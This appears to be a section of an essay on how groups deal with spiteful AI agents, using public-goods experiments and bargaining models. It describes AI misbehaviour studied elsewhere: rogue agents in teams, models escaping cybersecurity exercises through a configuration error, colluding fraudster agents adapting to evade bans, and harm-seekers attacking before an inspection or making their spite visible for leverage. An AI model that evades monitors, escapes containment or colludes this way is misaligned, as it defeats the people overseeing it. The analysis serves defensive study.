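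Groups of people can manage exclusion well. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) put 128 students into groups of 16. In each of 15 rounds, every player received 10 experimental dollars and chose how much to put into a common pot. Each dollar in the pot paid 20 cents to every member, so the group gained from contributions, but each player earned more by keeping the money. In some games, players could also vote to expel one another. If at least half the group voted against a player, that player spent the remaining rounds in a second group with half the income, and those who had voted for the expulsion paid a small fee.

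Without expulsion, average contributions fell from 67 per cent of income in the first round to 8 per cent in the last. When the same players then played with expulsion, contributions started at 83 per cent and reached about 98 per cent by round 12. These groups expelled 4.5 members on average, nearly always the lowest contributor. Average earnings rose even counting the expelled players. *Ostracism and the provision of a public good* (Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero, 2010) also found that exclusion raised earnings, although it made the groups smaller.

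Most of this success came from the threat of expulsion. Low contributors who received a few votes usually gave more afterwards and stayed in the group. In the last round, when nobody could vote any more, contributions dropped sharply. The threat had controlled the free-riders without changing their motives. A harm-seeker could likewise behave well until exclusion no longer mattered. Expelled players had no way to hurt the group, but an expelled AI agent might.

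AI agents may be more reluctant to exclude one another. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes an experiment in which five language-model agents shared a fishery, wrote its laws as computer code and voted on them. When the fishery couldn't feed all five, the agents often proposed laws to remove a member but rarely passed them. In a controlled comparison, voters approved a removal 8 per cent of the time when a preview named the agent that would be removed immediately, and 55 per cent when the law deferred the removal to a future crisis. An agent didn't have to do anything wrong to be removed, so voters might treat a proven harm-seeker differently. Still, the result suggests that targets should agree on a rule for exclusion before they know which agent it will exclude.

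A harmless agent loses one partner if a single target wrongly excludes it, but may lose its whole livelihood if everyone does. Expulsion in Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment was also permanent, so a player expelled by mistake could not have returned.

### Containment

Containing an agent requires control over things it relies on, such as computers, network connections, permissions or money. A target can restrict what a rival's agent does on the target's own systems, but needs help from the agent's owner, the company that hosts it or a government to restrict it elsewhere. A harmless agent that was misclassified can usually continue some of its work, and the target can lift the restrictions later.

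Milder containment can work better than complete isolation. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) reports on a system that looks for malicious agents in a team of language models by monitoring their internal activity. When the system isolated the agents it flagged, the team completed 68 per cent of its tasks and 15 per cent of attacks succeeded. When the system instead corrected the flagged agents' internal activity and left them working, the team completed 98 per cent of its tasks and 5 per cent of attacks succeeded. This correction requires control of an agent's internals, which a target would rarely have over somebody else's agent.

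Containment can fail by accident, as it did when a configuration error let Anthropic's models out of their cybersecurity exercises. It can also fail by covering too little. Restricting one copy of an agent doesn't restrict the others, and an owner who is the real harm-seeker can run a different agent.

### Pre-emption

A strong enough target can attack without anyone else's agreement. To succeed, it has to disable every copy of the agent that could retaliate, and it may not know how many there are. If the agent was harmless, the target has destroyed it for nothing and given the agent's owner and allies a reason to fight. Other agents may also reasonably conclude that the target is dangerous.

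Fearon gives two reasons why even states that understand each other's motives perfectly might attack first. One is that the side that strikes first may be more likely to win. In the earlier example, a fight destroys 40 of 100 units, and each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 60. If striking first improves those odds, each side needs a larger share to prefer peace. Once the first attacker's chance of winning exceeds 83 per cent, no division of the 100 units can give both sides enough. If A has a spite weight of 1, this limit falls to 67 per cent.

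The other reason is that an opponent is growing stronger, which creates the commitment problem described earlier. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total value of peace minus the sum of what each side could secure by force. Suppose war destroys 40 per cent of everything in dispute and both sides care almost as much about the future as the present. The declining side is then sure to attack if the other's chance of winning is about to jump by more than 67 percentage points. If war destroys only 10 per cent, a jump of just over 11 points is enough.

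In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this reasoning to conflict between AI systems and people. Goldstein argues that AI capabilities could jump suddenly as training scales up or as AI systems improve themselves, and that such jumps are harder to bargain over than gradual growth.

In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, not because it fears being attacked. A target facing a harm-seeker may fear both. If the harm-seeker also enjoys fighting, the bargaining surplus is smaller, so a smaller shift in power can start a war.

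Better information doesn't always prevent such wars. Powell argues that war between Britain and Germany became more likely as Britain learned more about Hitler in the 1930s, because Britain wouldn't concede as much as Hitler wanted. Inspection could similarly lead a target to attack even if nobody has made a mistake.

Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains research by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who found that a state won't start arming if others would see it and attack before it finished. Preventive war therefore requires some uncertainty about who is arming. If agents could see one another gaining power, they might fight fewer preventive wars, but the threat of attack won't deter an agent that would welcome it.

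### Attacking before the inspection

Inspection can shift power towards the targets. Once they have identified a harm-seeker, they can shut it out and prepare their defences, so a harm-seeker that expects detection, like a declining state, may have reason to attack before its position weakens. Goldstein notes that a side expecting a preventive attack may also strike first.

Suppose an attack today is worth 40 to a harm-seeker, and targets have announced an inspection for next month. If the inspection identifies the harm-seeker, the targets will exclude it, leaving it with 10. One harm-seeker, the planner, is preparing a larger attack, worth 100, to launch after the inspection. Another, the settler, is moderately spiteful but has an agreement with its neighbours worth 50, so without the inspection it would never attack.

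| Chance of detection | Planner's value of waiting | Settler's value of waiting | Who attacks today, for 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 50 | Neither |
| 20% | 82 | 42 | Neither |
| 50% | 55 | 30 | Settler |
| 80% | 28 | 18 | Both |

The planner attacks early if the chance of detection is above 67 per cent, and the settler if it is above 25 per cent. An announced inspection can therefore provoke an early attack. If the targets lose as much as the attacker gains, an inspection with an 80 per cent chance of detection reduces their loss to the planner from 100 to 40. With the settler, it causes a war in which they lose 40 and which would not otherwise have happened. Targets gain overall only if there are more than two planners for every three settlers.

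A surprise inspection gives neither agent time to react, at least the first time. After that, harm-seekers will expect more inspections, and that expectation can also prompt an impatient agent to attack, as in the earlier example of repeated inspections.

Targets can reduce the danger by treating identified agents less harshly. If they promised containment worth 45 to the agent, instead of exclusion worth 10, neither agent would attack early at any detection rate, provided they believed the promise. Alternatively, before announcing the inspection, targets could restrict everybody's ability to attack. If an immediate attack were worth only 15, both agents would wait even with an 80 per cent chance of detection, but the restrictions would also apply to harmless agents.

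### When visible spite pays

A spiteful agent can benefit from being identified. In the bargain over 100 units, B offers 50 to an A it knows is spiteful, but only 30 to a self-interested one. Macé and colleagues therefore consider whether making an AI less spiteful could backfire by leading competitors to offer it worse deals.

They expect the effect to be fairly small because other agents will tend to underreact to changes in how spiteful an AI is. Those agents may not know enough about what shapes the AI's preferences, or may already have made commitments that don't depend on its spite. Inspection weakens the first reason. The easier it is to read an agent's preferences, the more a spiteful agent can gain from showing them.

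*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an advanced AI might change its own preferences for this purpose. In the paper's example, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that visibly can't bear to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents will get nothing.

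If everyone else accommodates these hardliners, they could become common. Suppose flexible agents split the money evenly with each other and accept $20 from a hardliner. Hardliners then earn more than flexible agents until they make up 60 per cent of the population. At that point both types average $32, whereas everyone would get $50 if there were no hardliners.

How much a warning is worth to a target depends on the target's policy on threats. Suppose A threatens to do 40 units of damage to B, losing 10 itself, unless B pays it 20. If A is self-interested, it is bluffing, but if it has a spite weight above one quarter, it would carry out the threat. If one threatener in five is that spiteful and B can't tell which, B loses 8 on average by refusing to pay, compared with 20 by paying every time.

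An accurate warning lets B pay only the spiteful threateners, which reduces its average loss to 4. If B refuses to pay anyone, it can still use the warning to prepare. Suppose that whenever A is spiteful, B spends 5 on defences that halve the damage. B then loses 25 to each spiteful threatener, or 5 on average.

When one in five threateners is spiteful, giving in looks slightly better than refusing. But giving in rewards every agent that can prove it is spiteful, so owners have a reason to build more of them. Refusing gives them no such reason. Once more than a quarter of threateners are spiteful, a target that gives in loses more than it would have lost by refusing when the share was one in five.

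Paying A may not keep B safe either. A spiteful A still gains from doing the damage after taking the money, so B needs a binding promise from A not to do it. An A with a spite weight above 1.5 wouldn't make that promise, because it would rather do the damage than take the payment. Fearon describes a similar problem with concessions that make the other side stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it thought Stalin would use them to press for more.

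Refusal works best if threateners know about it in advance. States sometimes fight wars they expect to lose to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate, but a readable agent could show its policy instead. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could visibly give itself a strong aversion to paying blackmailers, who would then leave it alone. This would deter agents that want the payment, but not agents that mainly want to do damage, because they don't care whether the victim would have paid.

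A target could also give harm-seekers something less valuable to attack. Clifton describes surrogate goals, where an AI treats a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as seriously as a threat against what its overseer values. If the threatener chooses the harmless threat and carries it out, the overseer loses little. But a spiteful agent that could read the AI's code might recognize the surrogate goal and attack what the overseer values instead.

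### Alliances among harm-seekers

Harm-seekers could also use inspection to find one another, much as carriers of a greenbeard gene do. Whether they could cooperate would depend on whom they wanted to harm. In the example of dividing 100 units, two agents with generalised spite and weights above 1 have no peaceful bargain with each other. Agents that are hostile only to the same third group don't have this problem, so they are more likely allies.

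Macé and colleagues warn that spite might also make AIs that share human values less likely to form alliances to deter those that don't. Inspection could strengthen the defenders' alliances as well as the attackers' if it helps the defenders find partners they can trust.

The closest experiments use agents instructed to cheat, not agents that value harm. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), two attackers always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everybody else. With most of the language models tested, the other agents ended up better off than the attackers because they cross-checked public reports and stopped cooperating with agents that repeatedly defected.

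Harm-seekers can also learn from their allies' exposure. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) describes a simulated social network with 100 honest agents and 10 fraudsters. After each round of bans, the remaining fraudsters studied their banned accomplices' public posts and changed their own behaviour. The system didn't ban any honest agents, but the share of fraudsters it detected fell from about 90 to 75 per cent.

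### Accusation as a weapon

If targets exclude or attack agents with a reputation for spite, an aggressor can use a false accusation to turn others against a rival or to justify an attack it already wanted to make. This is easier for an agent that has inspected its rival's code in private, because nobody else can check what it found. The accusation may also be hard to disprove, since an agent can look vengeful when it punishes cheats for good reasons, or guilty when it refuses inspection to protect its secrets, as Iraq did.

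Hostile reports are familiar enough that *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) includes them in its criteria for classifying agents' private messages. A message can count as hostile if an agent uses official complaints to get another agent banned or penalised.

Groups of AI agents may be easy to mislead. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents dealing with strangers can't tell hostility from a failure to coordinate. It cites a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify hidden enemies among them. The hidden enemies won 70 per cent of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. In other research it cites, one persuasive adversary reduced the accuracy of a group debate by 10 to 40 percentage points.

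### Safer ways to respond

Targets can begin with an easily reversed response, such as lower stakes or closer monitoring, and become stricter only if the evidence gets stronger. Some evidence suggests that people resent milder exclusion less. In *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma* (Solda and Villeval, 2017), groups of four decided how much to take from a shared account over 20 rounds. Any two members could exclude another, who later returned to the same group. When groups chose how long the exclusion lasted, members who returned after a short exclusion cooperated more and retaliated less. When the experimenters fixed the length, however, longer exclusion improved behaviour more.

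Treating a harm-seeker gently won't remove its motive. A gentle response helps more with harmless agents that targets have flagged by mistake, and with vengeful agents that a harsh response might provoke. But starting gently is dangerous if the first attack could be devastating. In that case, targets would have to contain the agent fully while they looked for more evidence.

Sharing the evidence makes false accusations easier to expose. An accuser could publish a test that others can repeat, or let several inspectors examine the accused agent in a secure box. Publishing the agent's code is riskier because it would reveal the agent's weaknesses to everyone. Even a published test can help harm-seekers that haven't yet been caught, as the fraudsters' adaptation suggests. Targets may therefore prefer to share some evidence only with inspectors.

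A right to re-inspection, preferably by an inspector that the accuser doesn't control, gives an accused agent a chance to clear its name. At the error rates used earlier, an independent second inspection would clear 95 per cent of the harmless agents that the first one flagged, but also 20 per cent of the harm-seekers. Allowing appeals is well worthwhile if targets would otherwise attack every flagged agent, but not if exclusion does harmless agents little damage and each harm-seeker could do a great deal. Targets could limit agents that pass on appeal to low-stakes dealings.

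Safeguards can also make agents less willing to act. Voters' support for removing an agent fell more when Rehm told them that removal required due process than when Rehm told them the agent would die. This reluctance may have been sensible, because the proposed law removed a named agent without requiring proof of wrongdoing. Targets of a real harm-seeker would need to agree in advance on what evidence is enough and who can order temporary containment, or the agent could attack while they were still deciding.
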